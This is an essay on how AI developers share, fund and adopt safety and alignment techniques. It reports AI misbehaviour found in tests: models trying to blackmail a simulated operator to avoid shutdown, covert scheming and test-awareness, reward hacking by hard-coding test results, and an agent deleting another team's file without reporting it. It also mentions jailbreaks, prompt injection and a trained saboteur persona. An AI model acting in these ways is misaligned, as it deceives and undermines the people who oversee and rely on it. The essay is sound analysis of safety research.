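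Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, then reversed the decision. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise that keeps the data needed to detect misuse in cloud storage the customer controls. The company developed the system with more than 100 customers and promised eligible customers zero data retention on two of its most capable models until the system was ready. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, former Anthropic researcher Shaya Zarkesh (2026) cites the reversal as a case of safety policy giving way to competitive pressure.

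The customers were willing to help design a safeguard, so they weren't indifferent to safety. Some also stood to gain from it, since Anthropic had seen misuse involving credentials stolen from business customers. But the company evidently thought it couldn't make them wait for their privacy until the safeguard was finished. The episode doesn't show what buyers would pay for a better-aligned model.

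If buyers do behave this way, a developer gains most by keeping secret the methods that make a model more reliable in everyday work. Methods that prevent only rare catastrophes attract few customers, so a developer loses little by sharing them. But Trout expected competing developers to neglect research on these methods, which would leave them with less to share.

### Leading by example without trust

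Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left about three months before publishing the letter in late November 2026. He argues that Anthropic's belief in its own good intentions has become a problem. People who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. The company also has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because the more it trusts them, the harder it is to defend its own acceleration.

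This is why he objects to the race to the top. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him as writing that when you have alienated the people you want to influence, "it is difficult to lead them by example". He wants competing developers to communicate, build trust and agree on shared standards. He also criticises Amodei for referring dismissively to an important disclosure by OpenAI.

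Zarkesh bases this on his time at the company and on hundreds of conversations since he left, with people at other developers, in AI safety and in the media. This is one person's judgement, though he also credits Anthropic with publishing valuable alignment research and setting important precedents. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to a Business Insider report cited in Faisal's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (2026). In his November essay, which isn't a reply to the letter, Amodei admits to many mistakes but maintains that the company's record validates its strategy.

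The objection is weaker for published techniques than for promises. OpenAI's engineers can test Anthropic's training method on their own model, so they don't have to trust Anthropic. They would need some trust to hand over records of their failures, or to slow down because Anthropic had promised to do the same. Zarkesh is mostly concerned with agreements that require this kind of trust.

The OpenAI disclosure he praises also concerns pacing. The company published figures on how well its base models predict text, which are among the industry's most closely guarded numbers, with no assurance that rivals would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", but accepts that OpenAI may favour a slowdown based on those figures because it would suit OpenAI's competitive position.

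## What do AI developers already share with one another?

Developers publish some of their safety research and also exchange information privately. The private exchange appears to be mostly about attacks on models and models' dangerous capabilities. Developers learn one another's methods for training better-behaved models mainly from published research, if at all.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

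The founders of the Frontier Model Forum wanted it to set up trusted ways of sharing safety information, but its members took 20 months to sign a first agreement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, explains that the members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year deciding what to include and arranging legal protection. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information.

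| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, warning signs of a cyberattack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

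The table has no category for alignment techniques. A member that found its model blackmailing people in tests, as Anthropic did, could report the behavior as a flaw, or perhaps under autonomy. But a training method that fixed the behavior would not fit well in any category.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive to train their own models more safely. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including safety research and creating artificial training data to fix known safety gaps. A member that learns of a weakness from a rival can therefore train against it, but may have to work out the training method itself.

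The Forum defends the narrow scope on practical grounds, saying it wants to bring together the teams working on a few serious risks and give them information they can act on. It also warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Jailbreaks are probably among the easiest things to share without raising those fears. A jailbreak that works on one company's model will often work on its rivals' models too, so everyone benefits from a warning, and the warning reveals little about how the company trains its models.

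The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The last of these could include something close to an alignment technique or just mean better filters. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It is withholding some of this material from the public because it could help attackers.

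Outsiders can't verify most of this. By May the Frontier Model Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it didn't describe any of them. Neither document gives the number of items exchanged or names the companies that contributed them, so outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute actively or two supply nearly everything while the other four only read it. A list of working jailbreaks should stay private, but publishing totals for each member would be harmless and would show whether anyone is free-riding.

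The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers that aren't members. This would include more companies, but sharing would still be limited to a select group.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The joint exercise that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August 2025 was more open, because anyone could read the results. Early that summer, each company had run its internal safety tests on models the other was already selling. They accessed the models through the usual developer interfaces, and each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Neither gave the other its training data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

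OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were good at putting a developer's standing instructions ahead of a user's conflicting requests, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models declined less often and made more mistakes.

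Anthropic tested o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for behaviours such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining human oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini about as well aligned as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with simulated misuse, including requests for help with biological weapons. All the models, including Anthropic's, at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

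The exercise gave customers a comparison that neither company fully controlled. But by the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, so they came too late to help anyone choose between the companies' newest models.

The companies remained rivals. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic accused OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. Researchers at both companies said they would like to test each other's models more regularly. The companies had no obligation to repeat the exercise, and it is unclear whether they have.

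### A standards body for the frontier

Cooperation became a bigger political issue in September 2026. On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He compared the work to cooperation between airlines and said it didn't require an antitrust waiver.

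One product of these talks is a plan for an industry standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

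Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentatively named their planned standards body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would write rules on how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and it would accredit outside auditors. How it would enforce these rules is still unknown. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but as of early December they do not appear to have announced it.

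None of these functions requires a company to share an alignment technique. A testing standard might specify how rarely a model should deceive its users and let each developer decide how to meet that target. Such a standard could still make sharing more likely, because a developer that kept failing the test would have a strong reason to look for a rival's method, and the rival could cite its test results as evidence that the method works. Incident reports might also spread knowledge of failures, if other members can see them.

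Membership is another open question. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, says the first assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. The working group also hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself, which a centre at the US Department of Commerce already does. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. The same objection would apply to a pool of alignment techniques if its founders could decide which smaller developers could join.

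### The White House Accord

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. The accord is two pages long and voluntary. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

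1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

All four operate inside a single company or between that company and its auditor. The part about cooperation is a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Those practices could include alignment techniques if the companies wanted, but a company could attend every meeting without revealing how it trains its models.

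The outside auditors might spread some knowledge by accident. An auditor that works for several developers will see which controls catch problems, and will probably give later clients better advice as a result, even if it keeps each client's secrets.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia later signed another set of voluntary commitments in Britain, the ten Dumfries House Principles on "human-centred" AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles III met developers in Scotland.

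### Paying for the research with public money

All these arrangements depend on companies choosing to share what they already know. A government can instead pay for new research and have the results published. This deals with the problem that Samuelson and Arrow identified, because a public funder doesn't need to earn its money back from the people who use the technique.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. The project began with £15 million and offered researchers grants of up to £1 million. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud business, which contributed computing time. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total rose to about £27 million, of which OpenAI provided £5.6 million.

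Competing companies are thus helping to pay for research that none of them owns. This arrangement resembles the cost-splitting in the three-developer example, except that taxpayers and charities also contribute. It suits the open-ended studies that Arrow expected companies to neglect, such as mathematical work on whether one AI system can reliably supervise another.

How much these grants add to the commons depends on their terms. The results become a public good if grantees must publish promptly, but might not if a sponsor can delay a paper or claim the rights to it. University researchers usually want to publish anyway because their careers depend on it, so they are good partners for a funder that wants open results. But they normally can't retrain the newest models, which makes it harder for them to find out whether a method works on those models. Grants also don't release anything that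 developers have already discovered and kept to themselves.

£27 million is also a small sum for this industry. It can support dozens of academic projects but would not pay for training a single frontier model. Since a published technique helps developers everywhere, each government, like each company, is tempted to let somebody else pay.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also proposes that the institute work out good technical practice with developers, without imposing requirements on them. This work could later inform formal standards.

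### Does voluntary cooperation keep binding rules away?

Some critics think arrangements like these do harm because they give politicians a reason not to legislate. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make a version of this argument about the technology itself. They draw on Wu's 2003 analysis of file-sharing networks, which described two ways to reduce the burden of a law. One is to avoid the existing law, for example by designing software that falls outside its definitions, and the other is to influence what the law becomes. Yew and Judge place safety evaluations and alignment techniques in the second group. They argue that by presenting these as proof that they are dealing with the risks, companies can steer regulators away from mandatory requirements and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

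Yew and Judge's examples include Anthropic's response to a proposed California safety law in 2024, in which Amodei said that one reason not to legislate too prescriptively too soon was that the science of evaluation was immature. That may well have been true, and it also suited the company. Yew and Judge argue that a technique can make models safer and still help a company escape regulation.

The White House Accord fits this account fairly well. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

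The planned standards authority fits less well, because voluntary cooperation followed the failure of a public scheme and so can't have caused it. According to Stan, the three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Their cooperation could still weaken the next attempt at a public scheme, if legislators decide that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

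The usual reply to the critics is that companies can start now, while a law may take years. In September, Claims Journal reported that Congress had a slim chance of passing any of the AI proposals before the end of the year. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Lawmakers should also find it easier to write good rules if companies have already tried them. But the Forum's members took a long time to agree on three categories of information, which somewhat weakens the argument that companies can act faster.

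Critics have a stronger case against industry standards than against shared techniques. A company that helps write standards gains influence over what regulators expect of everyone, but publishing a training method gives a company little power over the rivals that use it. Private exchanges fall in between. The Frontier Model Forum advises against designing sharing schemes that trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. The Forum is probably right, but following its advice means that six competitors could know about a serious flaw in a widely used model before any regulator does.

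## Do rivals adopt the alignment techniques that are published?

A race to the top depends on rivals adopting what the leader publishes. Amodei writes only that other companies "could" adopt published safety methods, and the evidence that they do is patchy. Outside researchers adopt new techniques within months, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has named an Anthropic method in a technical report. The big American companies rarely disclose which techniques they have adopted from one another.

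### What would count as adoption

The clearest evidence of adoption is a rival's technical report that names the method and explains how the company used it, though the company may have borrowed the name and changed the procedure. An independent replication shows that people without the inventor's files can make the method work, but not that any company has used it in a product. A change in how a rival's models behave matters most, but it is the hardest to attribute to the method because developers change their data, scoring rules and model size at the same time.

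A developer's silence about a rival's alignment technique is weak evidence that it hasn't adopted the technique. Developers of closed models publish long accounts of how their models did on safety tests but say much less about how they trained them. No rule requires a company to credit a rival for a training idea, and doing so tells customers that the rival had the idea first. Developers that release their models' weights usually describe their training in more detail, so a count of acknowledged borrowings will overstate how much they borrow compared with closed developers.

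Sometimes the only visible sign of adoption is a shared term. OpenAI calls its statement of how its models should behave the Model Spec. In 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed a method called "model spec midtraining", which teaches a model the content of such a document. Anthropic's researchers evidently read OpenAI's work, but the shared term doesn't show whether they also adopted a training method from it.

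### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* in December 2022. In its method, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle, revises it, and then trains on the revisions. Later, a model compares pairs of answers using such principles, and its choices provide the reward signal. These comparisons replace much of the human ranking of answers in the older method of learning from human feedback.

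Google researchers tested the later stage within a year. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) found that feedback from a model worked about as well as feedback from people for summarising text and for making a chatbot helpful and harmless. This replicated half the method, but it doesn't establish that Google trained its products this way.

DeepSeek used Anthropic's constitutional AI method in a product. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published two years after Anthropic's paper, names the approach and cites Bai and colleagues. DeepSeek could score many maths and programming answers automatically, by checking the final result or running the code. Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no such check, so the company used V3's own votes on the answers as feedback. DeepSeek credits the method with better results on subjective evaluations.

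Anthropic presented Constitutional AI mainly as a way to make a model harmless, whereas DeepSeek valued it for improving answers that are hard to score. The main comparison of finished chat models in DeepSeek's V3 report covers English, code, mathematics and Chinese but includes no safety test, so it doesn't show whether the method made V3 safer. Anthropic now lets anyone reuse the text of Claude's constitution, but a company that adopts the method can write whatever principles it likes.

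This is the best-documented case of a competing developer adopting a published alignment method, and the developer had a commercial reason to adopt it. Methods without a commercial benefit probably spread more slowly.

### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., December 2024) describes OpenAI's method for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A model first answers difficult requests with the relevant safety rules included in the prompt, and a grader keeps the examples that apply the rules well. OpenAI then trains the model on those examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with answers scored by a grader that is given the rules.

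In September 2025, OpenAI itself published an extension of the method with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They trained the o3 model on rules against scheming, and the rate of covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

Academics took up the idea quickly. For *STAR-1* (2025), Wang and colleagues wrote 1,000 examples that reason from safety policies and used them to train open models derived from DeepSeek's R1. Safety scores rose by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, and reasoning scores fell by about 1%.

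No rival frontier developer appears to have said that it trains its models with OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and similarities between methods don't prove adoption. In Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why" recipe, for example, Claude also writes training replies with the relevant principles in view, but Anthropic had been training models on replies revised to follow written principles since 2022. If an idea did pass between the two companies, outsiders can't tell in which direction.

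### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025 two teams published papers on the same method, both called *Inoculation Prompting*. Training data sometimes contain behaviour that a developer doesn't want, such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The method gives each training example an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. The model then learns to misbehave when told to, and is less likely to do so without the instruction.

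In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on programming answers that cheated, passing the one visible test by hard-coding the expected result. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training. The method also worked against flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

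The team included researchers at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and released its code. A month later, Anthropic reported that it had begun using the method to train Claude. This shows that the company had confidence in the work, but not that a rival adopted it.

Researchers soon found weaknesses in the technique. Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction made it much less effective. Models trained on insecure code can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, and *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that a prompt mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented this, while one that mentioned being "evil" did somewhat less well. The misbehaviour was also easy to bring back, even with a prompt telling the model that it writes secure code.

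*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in several set-ups the inoculation prompts often failed to produce the bad behaviour in the untrained model, perhaps because it refused harmful requests. Prompts that produce the behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate better, so the researchers generated ten rewordings of one prompt and picked the best, which asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

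*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied the method at an earlier stage of training and used an invented word in the instructions. On tests similar to the training data, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, 0.38 with a prompt that mentioned a sandbox and 0.51 with one that mentioned quarantine. Negating the instruction often failed to prevent the misbehaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, also suggests that the method makes a behaviour less common by default but that prompts can still elicit it.

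A company that read only the original paper might have deployed inoculation prompting without knowing what the later papers found. A commons needs follow-up research like this, and outsiders could do it because they had open models to experiment on. But none of these papers shows a rival using the method to train a commercial model.

### Character training

Anthropic said in 2024 that it trained Claude to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but it didn't disclose the full procedure, so outsiders had to reconstruct it to test the idea. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, November 2025) presented the first open implementation.

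Maiya and colleagues trained small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google to adopt 11 different characters. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answered questions in that character, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they trained it on those too.

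To measure the effect, they had each model choose between pairs of traits and ranked the traits by how often the model picked them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The same recipe therefore gave similar characters to models from three companies, with little or no loss on common benchmarks. These characters also held up better against attempts to break them than characters set by a prompt alone.

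This is good evidence that the general approach transfers between small models. It can't show how closely the recipe matches Anthropic's, or whether it would work as well on a frontier model. One of the 11 characters was a saboteur that hid malice in helpful-sounding advice, so people can also use the technique to instil a bad character.

Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's four authors, works at Anthropic. Outsiders can't know how much his experience helped, but a team without it might have taken longer.

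### Why reading the paper isn't enough

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the name *absorptive capacity* to a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, understand it and apply it. They argued that firms build this ability largely by doing research of their own. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they wrote a firm's stock of useful knowledge as

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θR* + *T*).

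Here *M* is the firm's own research, *R* is its rivals' research, and *θ* is the share of *R* that spills over. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university work. *γ* is the firm's absorptive capacity, a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises as the firm does more research itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals do 100 units of research, 80% of it spills over, and universities add another 50. Every firm can then draw on 130 units of outside knowledge. A firm with a safety team that does 40 units of research and can absorb 60% of that knowledge ends up with 118 units. A firm that does 5 units and can absorb 10% ends up with 18.

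In the model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, a firm receives its rivals' spillovers however little research it does. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that a firm must do its own research to absorb its rivals' work, free-riding on published alignment research is harder than it looks, since it requires employing people who could have done some of that research themselves. Spillovers can even encourage a company to do more research, because there is more for it to absorb. But the companies that most need help with safety may have too few safety researchers to use what others publish.

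Tacit knowledge adds to the problem, because researchers seldom write up the failed versions of an experiment that came before the one that worked, though a rival might save months by hearing about them. This knowledge mostly spreads when people change jobs. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, joined Anthropic in May 2024. Someone in that position isn't allowed to take code, data or confidential documents to a new employer, but brings years of experience in judging which approaches are worth trying.

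Hiring spreads know-how, but not necessarily to the companies that need it. If responsible practices attract staff, as Amodei says, then rivals in the race to the top also lose some of the people who could help them improve. A careless developer might have free access to every published method but nobody left who can make any of them work.

### Large gaps in how models behave

The newest models differ in how well they behave, which suggests that published techniques don't reach every developer or don't work equally well everywhere. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has run it on 20 models and keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

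*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives the rates for some of the models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
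| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough because there are so few scenarios. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to the OpenAI models is uncertain. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Neither the small sample nor Gray Swan's business with developers could plausibly explain a difference as large as 1% versus 60%.

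Cheating rates also differ within Google. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although no trade secret stops Google's teams from learning from each other. Google may have found a better method between releasing the two models, or it may have spent less effort on Flash, its faster and cheaper line. Knowing a technique evidently doesn't guarantee that all of a company's models benefit from it.

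These results can't show whether a developer adopted a rival's technique. A low rate might reflect a rival's published method, a secret one, cleaner training tasks or a model that is better at recognizing when it is being tested. The rankings also depend on the hazard tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. To measure the effect of one technique, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it and give both versions the same test, but Gray Swan has access only to the finished products.

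The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that the rate of cheating was unrelated to how capable a model was, and that the researchers suspected it depended on the techniques used in training and alignment. If they are right, sharing better techniques could narrow the differences between models.

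### From one model to another

Alignment training can fail to carry over to new contexts even within one company's model. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A rival applying the same method to a different model has less information than Anthropic, which knows its own data and can inspect its model's internal workings.

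An alignment method can also become less effective on newer models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to apply rules in its written reasoning, so a developer would need to check that it still works when the model writes out less of its reasoning.

Part of a published technique can fail on a particular model, as happened with inoculation prompting. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the bad behaviour. This was a useful guide in four of their five cases, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. It failed on the base version of Qwen 2, where none of the instructions produced any cheating, probably because the model hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

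*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. They searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and tried to improve the model's scores on publicly available safety tests. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

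Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results. For problems that a public test measures well, a developer with good agents may therefore gain less from a rival's technique than from a shared test that shows whether a technique works. Agents could also partly make up for a lack of absorptive capacity. This doesn't yet apply to problems that nobody can measure reliably, such as whether a very capable model is hiding its intentions.

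A commons of alignment techniques may therefore need replications as well as papers. Outside researchers could try each new method on open models from several companies and publish both failures and successes. Only the developers can retrain their closed frontier models, so they would have to repeat the most promising experiments on those models themselves. A company that tried a rival's method could publish the rate of misbehaviour before and after without revealing much about how it trains its models.

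## Which safety work can be shared without exposing proprietary training?

Safety work varies in how easily it can be separated from a developer's training. An evaluation needs only a finished model's answers, whereas a reward model is part of training because it scores answers during the process. The table compares eight kinds of work on this basis. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and there are exceptions. For example, an incident report can reveal more than a carefully written training recipe if the report is written carelessly.

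| Kind of work | What a rival learns about the developer's training | Usefulness without that detail | Form of sharing that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Where it failed, and sometimes why | High for spotting the same failure, lower for fixing it | Members' pool or intermediary first, public summary later |
| Evaluations and testing tools | Very little | High | Open publication, with some private test questions |
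| Threat information | Little | High, but often short-lived | Members' pool |
| Theory | Almost nothing | High for researchers, slow to reach products | Open publication |
| Interpretability methods | Little from the method, more from findings about one model | High, since rivals can study their own models | Open publication, with a demonstration on an open model |
| Training recipes | What the developer trains on, in what order, and what failed | Moderate, since small details can decide whether a recipe works | Open publication, perhaps after a delay |
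| Training data and reward models | A great deal | Low, since the detail is the product | Licence, or publication of small purpose-made datasets |
| Access to model internals | Potentially almost everything | Low, since researchers need the real model | Supervised access on the developer's computers |

Incident reports are the hardest safety work to classify as shareable or not. A developer can describe an agent that deleted another team's files without saying how it trained the agent, and rivals will still know what to look for. But to help rivals prevent the same behavior, the developer may have to explain the cause, which could be a badly designed training task.

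Threat information is easier to share, and the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange it. Some work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is easier to share than other work. A method for detecting deception inside a model can work on any company's models, but a detailed map of what one commercial model has learned may reveal what its developer trained it on.

### What rival countries could share

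*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers a harder version of the problem, in which the partners are countries such as the United States and China. It judges four areas of safety work by four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

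Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, came out safest, with minimal risk on all four counts. Countries that write a protocol together mostly record what they already know. Verification came next. It covers ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Partners can limit checks to agreed facts, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Some risk remains, because inspectors who visit a data centre to check its chips may also learn about its security.

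Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations and infrastructure as riskier. Testers looking for a dangerous ability have to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing this can also improve a product. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which raised models' scores on many tasks and which some developers later built into their reasoning models' standing instructions. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking also contain specialist knowledge. Infrastructure includes shared computing clusters, which a partner could use to train a harmful system. Bucknall and colleagues don't tell countries to avoid either area, and they see little sensitive information in general testing software.

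Alignment training isn't among the four areas, but one of the paper's historical examples suggests when a country might share it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The United States also benefited from the lower risk of accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. An alignment technique could likewise be explained without revealing sensitive information if it worked without the inventor's data or reward model.

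### A ranking for companies

An informal analysis of nine practices at AI companies lists alignment techniques, evaluations and cybersecurity among those that are harder to share, and suggests that companies exchange these directly or within a small industry body. It recommends sharing most of the others widely, including risk assessments, outside audits and background checks. It is inconsistent about incident reports, calling them low-risk in one place and high-risk in another because a report can alert rivals to what a model can do.

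Both rankings include cautions about sharing evaluations, but for different reasons. Bucknall and colleagues worry about leaking weapons knowledge and tricks for improving performance. The concern in the company analysis is that a test will draw competitors' attention to an ability that is dangerous but profitable.

The two sources seem to disagree about security, but mostly because they consider different levels of detail. Bucknall and colleagues think countries could agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their actual defences secret. The company analysis notes that cybersecurity firms do something similar, publishing general advice and exchanging the details in closed groups. It ranks security as hard to share because the ranking concerns those details.

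The analysis rates alignment techniques as risky mainly because they are difficult to separate from gains in capability, and it also cites companies' fears about liability and antitrust law. These concerns differ somewhat from the concern about exposing proprietary training. A mathematical result could help every developer build a stronger model without revealing anything about how its discoverer trains one. Rivals could learn a lot about a company from a list of its failed training runs, even if the list didn't make anyone's models more capable.

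### Inspect and Petri

Testing tools are easy to share without exposing proprietary training. The UK AI Security Institute released its Inspect toolkit as open-source software in May 2024. Researchers use it to build multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the results and keep logs that others can examine. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and over 240 people have contributed to Inspect itself, according to the institute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments use it too.

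Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of samples through its own testing software when it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* cites avoiding duplicated effort, the usual economic argument for precompetitive work, as one reason for the switch.

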